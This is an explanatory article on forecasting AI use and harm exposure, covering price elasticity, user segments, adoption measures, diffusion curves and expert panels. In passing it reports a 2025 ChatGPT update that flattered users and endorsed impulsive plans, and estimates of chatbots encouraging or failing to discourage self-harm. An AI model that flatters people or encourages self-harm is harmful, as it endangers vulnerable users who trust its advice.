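# Forecasting AI use and risk exposure when users respond to capability and price

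## What forecasts of AI use and risk exposure contain

A forecast of AI use estimates how many people and organisations will use AI systems over a future period, how heavily, and for what. Companies that run the systems need these forecasts to decide how much computing capacity to buy. Insurers, regulators and safety teams need them because harm grows with use. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every million conversations, it gives one a week at a million conversations a week and a thousand a week at a billion.

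The natural way to estimate future harm is to test the model (the trained program that produces the text, code or actions), work out how often it misbehaves, and multiply that rate by expected use. Expected use is the weak part of this calculation, because when a product gets cheaper or better, some people start using it, some use it more, and some bring it tasks they would not have given the old version. A forecast can therefore be right about the model and wrong about the harm. How many of these responses to include is a practical question, and including all of them may not be best, because each one adds another estimate that could be wrong.

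### Capability, uptake, incidence and severity

People often conflate four quantities. Capability is what a model can do. Uptake is how many people or organisations use a capability, and how intensively. Incidence is the rate at which a specified misbehaviour or harm occurs per use, for example per 100,000 messages. Severity is how much damage each occurrence does.

Any of these can change without the others changing. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) measures adoption from the configuration files that programmers write for their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Its reason for counting actual use is that "capability does not guarantee use". For anyone tracking harm, confusing uptake with incidence is more dangerous than confusing capability with uptake. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out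 that a raw count of AI incidents mixes people's willingness to report them, the scale of use, and the frequency of harm per use. A doubling of the count could come from any of the three.

The incidence of harm can also be divided into parts. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, separates the probability that a system fails in a given use from the probability that the failure causes harm despite the operator's controls. It also allows for harm without technical failure, when someone misuses the system or the system does what its designers intended. A low failure rate in testing is therefore weak evidence of a low incidence of harm.

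### Two meanings of exposure

The word "exposure" means something different in labour economics than in the study of risk. In labour economics, occupational exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could technically affect. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) count a task as exposed if a current AI system could at least halve the time it takes, at equal quality. They rated 18,796 occupation-task pairs this way.

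Even as a measure of capability, this involves a judgement. Some tasks would speed up only if somebody first built extra software or connected the AI to a company's systems, and by convention these tasks count half. No data can settle whether half is the right weight, but the weight determines whether the number of exposed workers is higher or lower under Mouchel and colleagues' usage-calibrated index than under the standard 2023 benchmark.

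An exposure score is a much less accurate measure of use. When Mouchel and colleagues matched tasks to usage records for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, only 7.6% of the matched tasks showed any recorded use. That figure is low partly because the records cover one company's product and leave out rarely seen tasks, but it is still too low for anyone to infer uptake from an exposure score. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to 141 countries in *The Jagged Global Economy*. They state explicitly that their measure is not a forecast of adoption, though it correlates with adoption across countries.

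Risk exposure is the number of occasions on which a given harm could occur, weighted by probability and severity where stated. Mengesha and colleagues define it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". It can be low when occupational exposure is high, and the reverse. An accountant who uses AI for spreadsheets all day has high occupational exposure but adds almost nothing to the risk exposure for self-harm. A fifteen-year-old who confides in a chatbot at night adds a good deal to it despite having no occupation.

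### The accounting identity

Putting the quantities together gives a formula that holds whatever one believes about AI:

**Expected harm = sum over segments of (users × uses per user × incidence × severity)**

A segment is a group of users or uses with similar behaviour, such as free chat users, programmers running agents, or criminals. For example, a segment of 10 million users who each use a system 20 times a month would have 200 million uses a month. This count is the simplest measure of risk exposure. If 3 uses per million go wrong, there would be 600 incidents a month. If each incident costs $500 on average, the expected harm is $300,000 a month.

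Several methods for pricing or limiting AI harm multiply how often harm could arise by its probability and severity. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, bases premiums on severity × probability × usage. It recommends measuring usage from records of requests or text processed, because the usual stand-in, company size, doesn't show whether a firm occasionally runs a summarising bot or has fleets of customer-service agents. For deliberate misuse, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply attack attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success, then add the results for the different routes of attack. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the failure rate in a safety test by how common the situation is in real life and by severity.

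Multiplying use by incidence is easy. Most of the difficulty is in matching units, because the incidence rate has to be per user if the forecast counts users and per message if it counts messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives two rates for roughly the same thing. It reports that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Applying the user rate to a count of messages would triple the estimate.

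It also matters what the rate measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplies the 0.15% by roughly 800 million weekly users and gets 1.2 million people a week. That figure is risk exposure. It doesn't measure how ChatGPT answered those people, so estimating incidents also requires the share of conversations in which the answer was bad.

### Price and elasticity

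Price is the most obvious thing that users respond to, and AI reaches them under several pricing arrangements.

- **Tokens** are the units of text, usually parts of words, in which providers count and bill use; buyers can neither store nor resell them, as *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) notes, so tokens sold are tokens used.
- **Subscriptions** charge a flat monthly fee, so that within the plan's limits one more question costs nothing.
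- **Paid programming access**, or an API, lets a customer's software send requests straight to a model and bills per token, with separate rates for text going in and text coming out.
- **Open-weight models** are models whose parameters anyone can download and run, paying for hardware instead of paying the developer.

Prices vary widely between models. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) uses an illustrative schedule, set within the range of commercial prices in September 2026, in which a top model costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, while a small one costs $0.20 and $1.20.

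The price elasticity of demand puts a number on the response:

**Elasticity = percentage change in quantity used ÷ percentage change in price**

It is normally negative. At an elasticity of −0.5, a 10% price cut raises use by about 5%. For big price changes the percentages compound, and if the elasticity stays constant along the way the right formula is:

**New use = old use × (new price ÷ old price)^elasticity**

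A 90% price cut at an elasticity of −0.5 multiplies use by about 3.2, whereas halving the 90% would give a rise of only 45%.

A single elasticity rarely fits all users. *State of AI* (2026) studies traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. It describes businesses that keep paying high prices for critical tasks, while hobbyists and automated pipelines move to cheaper models. Some of that movement is substitution, in which existing use shifts from one model to another and total use may not change.

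### What a fixed-behaviour forecast holds still

A fixed-behaviour forecast assumes that users' demand, mix and habits do not change with price or capability, while a responsive forecast lets at least one of them change. A fixed-behaviour forecast can still include a trend in user numbers or assume a better model with a lower failure rate.

| Term | Fixed-behaviour forecast | Responsive forecast |
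|---|---|---|
| Users | Today's number, or today's trend carried forward | Also moves with price, capability and access |
| Uses per user | Today's average in each segment | Rises or falls with price and usefulness |
| Mix of segments | Today's shares | Shifts towards segments that respond more |
| Incidence | Moves only if the model or its safeguards change | Also moves when people bring different tasks |
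| Severity | Today's average | Rises if people hand over tasks with more at stake |

The mix of segments is the easiest to overlook. The 10 million users in the earlier example might consist of 9 million chat subscribers, with 2 incidents per million uses, and 1 million programmers running agents, with 12 per million. At 20 uses each, the subscribers produce 360 incidents and the programmers 240, for the same total of 600. If the price of programming access then falls by 90%, the programmers might triple their use, while the subscribers, who pay a flat fee, keep theirs the same. Total use rises by 20%, from 200 million to 240 million, but incidents rise by 80%, to 1,080. A forecaster who predicted total use exactly but kept the old average of 3 incidents per million would have predicted 720. The average rises to 4.5 because programmers account for a larger share of use, a composition effect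 that occurs without any change in the model.

Those figures are invented, but Mengesha and colleagues have estimated figures for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They estimate that users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Incidence per relevant conversation therefore fell from 60% to 33%, but the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds. A forecast that predicted the fall in incidence exactly but held use at its 2024 level would have given about 1.3 million harmful conversations for 2025, a third of the estimate.

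The levels deserve little trust because the failure rates behind them come from OpenAI's tests on conversations it chose for their difficulty, and OpenAI warns that error rates in such tests do not represent ordinary traffic. For the exposure figures, Mengesha and colleagues applied the same 0.15% to every month and every company's chatbot, so the tripling reflects only growth in user numbers. A forecast that assumed fixed behaviour and had a good trend line would have predicted it. The estimate leaves out any increase in people's willingness to confide in chatbots over those two years, and OpenAI expects its percentages to shift as users' behaviour changes.

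Some evidence suggests that habits did shift. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew it within days. Tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits to several mistakes, including having no release test for this behaviour, so changing use does not fully explain the failure. But it also lists as a main lesson that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had not seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery can do far more damage when it concerns a plan to quit a job in a rage than when it concerns a cover letter.

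### The case against adding responses

Elaborate forecasting methods have a long record of doing worse than simple ones. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, gathered 97 comparisons from 32 papers and found no paper in which the balance of evidence favoured complexity. In the 25 papers with usable numbers, complex methods raised forecast error by 27% on average. They call a method complex if the people using the forecast cannot understand it, and they explicitly exclude the number of variables from the definition. An extra elasticity that a reader can check by hand therefore does not make a forecast complex, but a simulated society with dozens of fitted parameters almost certainly does.

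Their other warning applies to the accounting identity. They favour breaking a problem into parts, but note that when the parts are multiplied, the errors may multiply too. If each of the four terms is typically off by a factor of 1.5, in either direction and independently of the others, the product is typically off by a factor of about 2.25. If all four errors are in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of about 5.

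Epidemic forecasting is the closest thing to a direct test, because infections depend on behaviour and people change their behaviour as infections rise. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, studied 490,210 forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths from 61 models, then built a small model in which people take more precautions as deaths rise and relax as deaths fall. Their model beat the median of all the models when it included this feedback, but did worse than most of them when it didn't. They built it after the fact, which gives any model an advantage.

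Rahmandad and colleagues also found that many models did worse than a naive forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level. They attribute this to the same feedback, in which caution and relaxation keep pulling the epidemic back towards a steady state, so a forecast of no change captures part of the behaviour without modelling it. A no-change forecast may not have this advantage for AI use if a price cut simply leads to more use and nothing pulls it back.

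 A cheaper model tends to stay cheap, and the extra use tends to stay with it.

Measuring how users respond is the harder part. In *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) note that behavioural parameters are hard to recover from case counts, especially early in an outbreak, and that different accounts of behaviour can fit past data about equally well but imply different futures. In some of their simulations, small errors in the estimated incentives produced large errors in the predicted course of the epidemic. Forecasters of AI use are in much the same position as epidemic forecasters early in an outbreak, because they have a few years of data and prices keep changing.

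A forecaster can roughly judge whether to include a response by comparing the error from leaving it out with the error added by estimating it. Leaving out a response that would have tripled use makes the forecast wrong by a factor of three. Including it, with an estimate that is typically off by a factor of 1.5, raises the typical error of the four-term product only from a factor of about 2.25 to about 2.5. For a response that would have raised use by 20%, an equally uncertain estimate adds more error than it removes, so the forecaster does better to leave it out.

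## Measuring who uses AI now, and how much

Every forecast of AI use starts from an estimate of present use. Adoption rates published in 2026 range from 18% to 88%, mostly because they measure different things. A forecaster who picks the wrong rate can start with an estimate that is off by a factor of nearly five.

### Choosing what to count

The best quantity to count is the one that rises and falls with the opportunities for the harm in question. A chatbot encourages self-harm in a conversation with a person, so a forecaster should count people or conversations. An agent deletes a database by taking an action, so for that harm a forecaster should count actions rather than the company's employees.

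| Starting quantity | Risks it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People | Harm to the user, such as self-harm or bad medical advice | One question a month counts the same as hours a day |
| Firms | Risks each organisation runs once, such as dependence on a single supplier | A two-person shop counts the same as a bank |
| Work hours | Mistakes in work that people do with AI | Relies on memory and misses use that runs unattended |
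| Spending | Losses that business insurance covers | Free use counts as zero, and price cuts hide growth |
| Tokens | Faults that can turn up anywhere in the output, such as insecure code | Longer answers raise the count without any new use |
| Agent actions | Deleted files, wrong payments, break-ins | Public counts are scarce |

Spending figures come out quickly, but they are easy to misread when prices change. Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for businesses, tracks what its customers pay for AI. According to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), AI spending rose by 1.65% in October 2026 while the average price per million tokens fell by 21%. If both figures applied to the same purchases, token use rose by almost 29% that month.

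The evidence on agent actions is indirect. Ramp's economists reasoned that if agents were working on their own, more business use would fall at weekends. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. The economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use. That is a reason to tie agent use to working days for now, but the weekly pattern only shows when people start agents. It would look the same whether an employee launched fifty agents on a Tuesday morning or asked a chatbot fifty questions.

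### The main measures for the United States

Two of the main measures cover businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a supplement to the Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) gives the share of businesses that paid each AI company.

The other two cover individuals. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* collects surveys in which people report their own use. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) uses anonymised records from Microsoft's own products and adjusts them for internet access, population and the market shares of devices and operating systems.

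Three of the four have newer figures, from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), Ramp's October data, and *微软报告* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 on Microsoft's September release.

| Source | Population | What counts as use | Figure and date | Newer reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | US firms | AI in at least one business function | 18%, or 32% weighted by employment, November 2025 to January 2026 | 19.8%, early May 2026 (unweighted) |
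| Ramp | Businesses that pay through Ramp | A payment for subscriptions or tokens | 43.8% Anthropic, 39.8% OpenAI, August 2026 | 44.8% and 40.6%, October 2026 |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | US individuals | Generative AI at work or in personal life | 62%, May 2026 | None |
| Microsoft | US residents aged 15 to 64 | Any use of a generative AI product in the period | 28.3%, second half of 2025 | 33.0%, second quarter of 2026 |

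The Census rate for the whole second quarter was slightly higher, at just over 21%, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper cited by TechInformed (2026).

### Why the figures differ

Ramp's figure is more than twice the Census figure, mainly because the two cover different firms. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, notes that Ramp's customers lean towards technology and finance and warns that they may be early adopters. The difference in definitions alone would make Ramp's figure lower, since a firm whose staff use only free chatbots can count as a user in the Census but not at Ramp.

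A more selective sample gives an even higher figure. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its own small-business programme in August 2026, and 86% used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The 88% at the top of the range, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), describes "surveyed organizations" rather than all firms.

Adding Ramp's two percentages also double-counts the businesses that pay both companies. In October the percentages summed to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both companies.

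The Census supplement's 18% and 32% come from the same answers. The 18% is the share of firms that use AI. The 32% is weighted by number of employees, so it is the share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI, including people who never use it themselves. The second figure is much higher because large firms employ most people and are more likely to use AI. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of American firms but have 56.2% of the jobs (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*).

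Allen compares three surveys from the end of 2025. In the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI. In a household survey, 41% of workers used generative AI at work. In a survey of executives, the firms using AI employed 78% of the workforce. Allen thinks differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis probably explain most of the variation. They can't explain all of it, because weighting the Census answers by employment raises the 18% only to 32%.

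Question wording accounts for some of the remaining difference. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the measured rate immediately rose from about 10% to 17%. St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new question, which picked up uses in marketing, administration and finance. A trend line fitted across the change would therefore overstate growth in AI use.

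Estimates of AI use also depend on who is surveyed and which uses the questions cover. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some of the firms where workers used AI had not formally adopted it. The 23% figure is the better starting point for forecasting the risk that employees paste confidential files into chatbots, because a firm that has not adopted AI is unlikely to have set rules for its use.

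Among the measures of individuals, Microsoft's 28.3% and Stanford's 62% are 34 percentage points apart. The difference in dates explains little, since Microsoft's figure had risen only to 33.0% by the second quarter of 2026. Coverage probably explains more. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that Microsoft tracks only selected AI websites and apps. According to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), Microsoft's estimates rest mainly on Windows computers and Microsoft products and only partly capture Apple devices. Because so many people in the country use iPhones, Microsoft's figure probably misses some AI use.

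A separate poll supports the higher figure. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) found that 50% of adults had used an AI service in the past week. That is well above Microsoft's figure, even though the poll included people over 64 and counted only one week of use, both of which should lower the result. The surveys are the better guide to the level of use in the United States, although they depend on what people remember and admit to. Microsoft's series is more useful for comparing countries because it applies one method to all of them.

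### Why a headcount misleads

All of these adoption rates count light and heavy users alike, but firms differ greatly in how much they spend. In October 2026 the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while firms in the top 10% spent $801 and those in the top 1% spent $10,200. Ramp also reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. On those proportions, this revenue would rise by 20% if every firm outside the 1% doubled its spending, or if the 1% spent a quarter more, and neither change would affect the adoption rate.

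Spending is uneven inside firms too. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

Ramp's customers may be unusual, but a survey of firms by the Atlanta Fed (2026) found a similar pattern. More than half expected to spend at most $200 per employee on AI in 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. Ramp's median works out to $196 a year, so the two sources give similar figures for the typical firm, although they may define AI spending differently.

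The figure for the top 1% needs more care because the group is small and Ramp revises the figure often. Ramp first reported $7,205 for August. A month later, after Ramp added more AI vendors to its data, the figures in its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* implied about $8,570 for the same month. Comparing October with the first August figure gives growth of 42% in two months, but more than half of that comes from the revision. A forecaster should therefore take the whole series from one release.

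Chat users also differ in their access to the best models. Epoch AI's table lists 20 million paying users among ChatGPT's 500 million in April 2025, or 4%, down from 5.5% at the start of 2024. Search Engine Land reports that about 50 million people were paying in early 2026, when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. If that is right, the decline has stopped, though the paying share is still under 6%. In 2025 free users mostly had weaker models or tight limits on the best ones, so a failure rate measured on the top model applied to only a small minority of ChatGPT users.

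In a 2026 Epoch AI survey of American adults, people with employer-paid subscriptions were far more likely to use AI for work than people on free plans. Those who paid for their own subscriptions were in between.

Use per person can grow much faster than the number of users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported that the company's token volume rose fiftyfold between November 2023 and October 2024, while the number of ChatGPT users grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Epoch AI infers that tokens per user may have risen as much as twentyfold. That estimate is best read as an upper limit, because longer answers could explain part of the rise and Altman didn't specify which tokens his figure covered. Even if tokens per user rose only fivefold, a forecaster who counted only users would have missed most of the growth.

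Headcounts are still useful for forecasting some risks, such as harm to people who confide in a chatbot. Most of these people use free accounts, so a forecast based on spending would leave them out. Headcounts are less useful for forecasting damage by coding agents, because a few thousand engineers may affect that risk more than 100 million people asking for recipes.

### Dividing users into segments

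No single average describes both engineers and people asking for recipes, so a forecaster has to divide users into segments. A split is worth considering wherever groups differ in incidence, response to price, or access (which models they can use, with what safeguards, and on what terms).

Whether the split changes the forecast is a matter of arithmetic. Let *s* be a segment's share of present use, *g* the factor by which its use will grow, and *r* its incidence. A forecast without segments multiplies average growth by average incidence, and its error per present use is:

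**Error = Σ(s × g × r) − Σ(s × g) × Σ(s × r)**

This is the covariance of growth and incidence across segments, weighted by use. It is zero if every segment has the same growth rate or the same incidence, so splitting the forecast by segment changes the total only when segments differ in both. In the earlier example of chat subscribers and programmers, it is 5.4 − (1.2 × 3) = 1.8 incidents per million uses. Over the original 200 million uses, that is the 360 incidents that the forecast without segments missed.

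In practice the work can go in this order:

1. Choose the harm and the unit, then check what the source of the total leaves out. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), for example, covers messages on consumer plans only. It excludes business and education accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a forecaster would have to find those uses elsewhere.
2. Split by access first, into free chat, paid chat, employer accounts, programming access and open-weight models. Access is the easiest difference to observe, and it often brings the other two with it, because it determines whether people pay per token and which safeguards apply.
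3. Split again where incidence differs within one kind of access. Customer-support teams went from 0.8% of Ramp's classified spending in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. A support bot talks to the public and can mislead customers in ways that a coding tool can't, so a segment that was negligible in June deserved its own line by October.
4. Split by price response where buyers on the same terms would react differently, such as a hobbyist and a bank that both pay per token.
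5. Where one person falls into two segments, assign the uses and not the person. Someone with a free account at home and an employer's account at work belongs partly in each.
6. Put rough numbers into the error formula and merge any segments whose separation barely changes the total.

Splitting into further segments should stop when a new segment would have no growth or incidence data of its own, because using the overall average for both adds nothing to the forecast.

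Survey samples quickly become too small when users are divided into groups. Epoch AI (2026) polled 1,103 employed adults in July, asking which kind of subscription they used for work, and 469 had used AI for work in the past week. A percentage based on all 469 has a margin of error of up to about 4.5 points. Dividing them into eight equal groups would leave about 59 people in each and raise the margin to about 13 points, before any allowance for weighting. The percentages for two groups would then have to differ by nearly 20 points to be reliably distinguishable.

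Criminals are an exception to the stopping rule. A fraudster running a downloaded model doesn't have to pay any AI company and is unlikely to tell a pollster about the fraud, so no source in the table gives a usable count. Merging criminals into the average would assign them the same incidence as ordinary users, which is certainly wrong. They need their own segment with a wide range, even if that range is little better than a guess.

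## Making a baseline forecast with behaviour held fixed

After estimating present use, a forecaster needs a baseline, a projection of future use if people keep behaving as they do now. The forecaster then adjusts it for responses to price and capability. Forecasters can build a baseline by fitting a growth curve to past adoption, by asking experts, or by working out which jobs AI could help with. Each method holds something fixed, though it is often unclear what that is.

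### Diffusion curves

New products tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the people who might want one run out. The standard model of this S-shaped path, published by the marketing scholar Frank Bass in 1969, has three parameters.

- **m**, the ceiling, is the number of people or firms that will ever adopt.
- **p**, the coefficient of innovation, is the rate at which people adopt regardless of what others do, because of advertising, news or curiosity.
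- **q**, the coefficient of imitation, measures how much existing adopters speed up everyone else, through recommendation, example or competitive pressure.

If F is the share of the eventual market that has already adopted, then:

**Adoption rate among those yet to adopt = p + q × F**

Solving this for the share that has adopted after t years gives:

**F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))**

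Typical values are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year, the averages that Sultan, Farley and Lehmann found in a 1990 review of earlier applications. At the start, people adopt at a rate of 3% a year. Once a third of the market has adopted, the rate among the rest is about 16% a year. After five years, (p + q)t is 2.05 and e^(−2.05) is about 0.129, so:

**F(5) = 0.871 ÷ (1 + 12.67 × 0.129) ≈ 0.33**

About 33% of the eventual market has adopted by then. Adoption is fastest shortly after the sixth year, and the share reaches 81% after ten years.

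The 33% is a share of the firms that will eventually use AI, and the forecaster has to supply how many firms that will be. If 40% of firms will eventually use AI, 33% of them is 13% of all firms, and if 90% will, it is 30%.

A forecaster usually knows the current level of adoption better than the date the curve began. Suppose 20% of firms use AI today, close to the Census Bureau's rate for early May 2026. With the same p and q, the curve continues as follows.

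| Assumed ceiling | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of firms | 24% | 36% | 39% |
| 60% of firms | 26% | 49% | 58% |
| 90% of firms | 29% | 66% | 86% |

The highest and lowest forecasts are less than five points apart after one year, a smaller gap than the seven-point jump that followed the Census Bureau's change of wording. After five years, the highest is nearly twice the lowest. Learning the ceiling from the data will therefore take a long time, and a change in the survey could make it harder to identify.

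Rewriting the model in terms of N, the number of adopters so far, shows why early data are so little help:

**New adopters per year = p × m + (q − p) × N − (q ÷ m) × N²**

While N is small, the last term is negligible, so early data determine only the product p × m and the difference q − p. A forecaster could double the ceiling m, halve p, lower q slightly to keep the difference the same, and fit the early years almost equally well.

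Evidence about the ceiling has to come from elsewhere, such as the group that adopted first. According to Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026), 80% of the venture-backed businesses among its customers were paying for AI in March 2026. That rules out a 60% ceiling for such firms, but it is weak evidence about restaurants and plumbers. Without better evidence, I would be wary of any diffusion forecast with a single ceiling instead of a range.

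 A ceiling also depends on price and quality, because a firm that would never pay $30 a month for each employee might pay $3.

A Bass curve holds the ceiling, p and q fixed and counts only first adoption. Someone who tries a chatbot once counts as an adopter permanently, and the curve has no term for using it more, using it for something riskier or giving it up. It therefore supplies only the number of users in the accounting identity.

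### Adding price to the curve

Bass, Krishnan and Jain published a generalised version in 1994 that includes price and advertising. Leaving advertising out, it multiplies the adoption rate by a factor x:

**Adoption rate among those yet to adopt = (p + q × F) × x**

**x = 1 + b × (proportional change in price over the year)**

The coefficient b is normally negative, so a falling price makes x greater than 1. Suppose b is −1 (an invented value) and the price falls by 40% a year. Then x is 1.4, and each calendar year moves the market 1.4 years along the original curve. After five years the market is where it would otherwise have been after seven, at 55% of the ceiling instead of 33%.

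If the price falls by the same percentage every year, x is constant, and the generalised model produces exactly the same path as an ordinary Bass curve with p and q each 1.4 times as large. A forecaster could fit the ordinary curve perfectly without looking at prices, because the fitted p and q would include the price response.

As long as prices keep falling at that pace, the forecast that ignores them will be right, and adding a separate price response would count the same effect twice. But suppose prices stop falling after the third year. The fitted curve still predicts 55% adoption in year five, but actual adoption reaches only 46%.

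Even in the generalised model, a price cut only makes people adopt sooner. It doesn't change how many people eventually adopt or how much each of them uses.

### Expert panels

Experts can account for anything they think relevant, including user responses that trend curves leave out. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which consists of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from 4.1% in November 2024.

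Panelists predicted what percentage of work hours a future round of the St. Louis Fed's worker survey, or a similar study, would estimate as AI-assisted at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The question, its background note and its resolution rules specified no price for AI, so each panelist had to assume a price path or ignore price. Murphy and colleagues sorted the panelists' written reasons into six themes, such as how fast companies adopt new tools and whether manual workers have any use for them. Price was not one of the themes, though panelists did name cost when the institute separately asked about barriers to adoption.

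It is therefore hard to say what the 18% figure holds fixed. Some panelists may have allowed for a large fall in AI prices and others for no fall at all. A planner who expects prices to collapse can't tell whether the panelists have already raised the figure to account for this, or how much to raise it.

Another problem is that panelists saw a baseline of 2%, from an early version of the survey paper, while the 4.1% comes from a later revision. Their 18% forecast needs no adjustment if they were estimating the share directly, but if they were estimating growth from the baseline, they expected a ninefold increase, which would take the revised baseline to 37%.

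The experts' median forecasts for 2030 also varied widely. The middle half ran from 9% to 30%, and a tenth of the experts expected more than 40%. One panelist pointed out that if AI cuts the work on a legal brief from five hours to 30 minutes, the survey might count either five assisted hours or half an hour. If it counts half an hour, the measured share could fall even as AI takes over more work.

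Conditional forecasts partly solve the problem of hidden assumptions. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists and several comparison groups made two sets of predictions between October 2025 and February 2026. They based one set on their own expectations of AI progress. For the other, they assumed rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive.

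The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for annual GDP growth in 2050 was 3.5% in that scenario and 2.5% overall. Readers who disagree with the 14% can recalculate the overall forecast using their own probability, which they can't do with LEAP's 18%. If we treat the medians as averages, which is only roughly valid, the remaining scenarios imply growth of about 2.3%. Someone who thinks the rapid scenario is 40% likely would then forecast 2.8%.

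These scenarios still describe what AI can do but not what it costs. Many more companies would use an AI chief executive at $10 an hour than at $10,000 an hour. The forecasts are also about the economy, so they don't directly estimate uptake, though the economists' reasons are relevant to it. The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030 but expected growth to stay near its historical trend, partly because earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity.

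### How the forecasts have turned out

The LEAP forecast for 2030 won't resolve for years, but the survey behind it has continued. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the share of assisted hours at 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The panel's median forecasts were 4% for the end of 2025 and 8% for the end of 2027. Linear interpolation between them gives about 4.8% for May 2026, and measured use was about 30% higher than that. Much of the gap probably comes from the faulty baseline, since the panel's median for the end of 2025 was already below the revised figure for November 2024.

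If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year as it did over those 18 months, it will reach about 13% at the end of 2030. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate instead, it will reach about 23%. The panel's 18% is halfway between the two, so there is little reason to change it based on the new data.

For a shorter forecast, Good Judgment asked the public in December 2025 to predict the share of US businesses that would be paying for AI in April 2026, as measured by Ramp (*What will be the overall artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption rate*, 2025). In an early snapshot, apparently from the question's first day, the crowd gave a 39% chance that the share would be between 40% and 45%, and only a 10% chance that it would be 50% or more. The actual share was 50.6%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*.

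The crowd's median in that snapshot was about 44%, so the result was about 16% higher. Later forecasts may have been better. The forecasters also had unhelpful historical data. According to the question's introduction, growth had stalled in the second half of 2025, and the rate for April 2025 was 40.1%. In its 2026 report, Ramp put the rate for March 2025 at 35%. Unless adoption rose by five percentage points in a month, Ramp had revised its series between the two publications, and the revised series shows faster growth over the year.

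In April 2026 overall adoption rose by 0.2 percentage points, while Anthropic gained 3.8 points and OpenAI lost 2.9. An accurate forecast of overall adoption would still have missed the month's main change, the shift from OpenAI to Anthropic. That shift matters for any risk that is more common in one company's models than in the other's.

Forecasts of capability have been much less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports LEAP forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament. Participants in that tournament also underestimated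 AI progress, and the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, underestimated it most.

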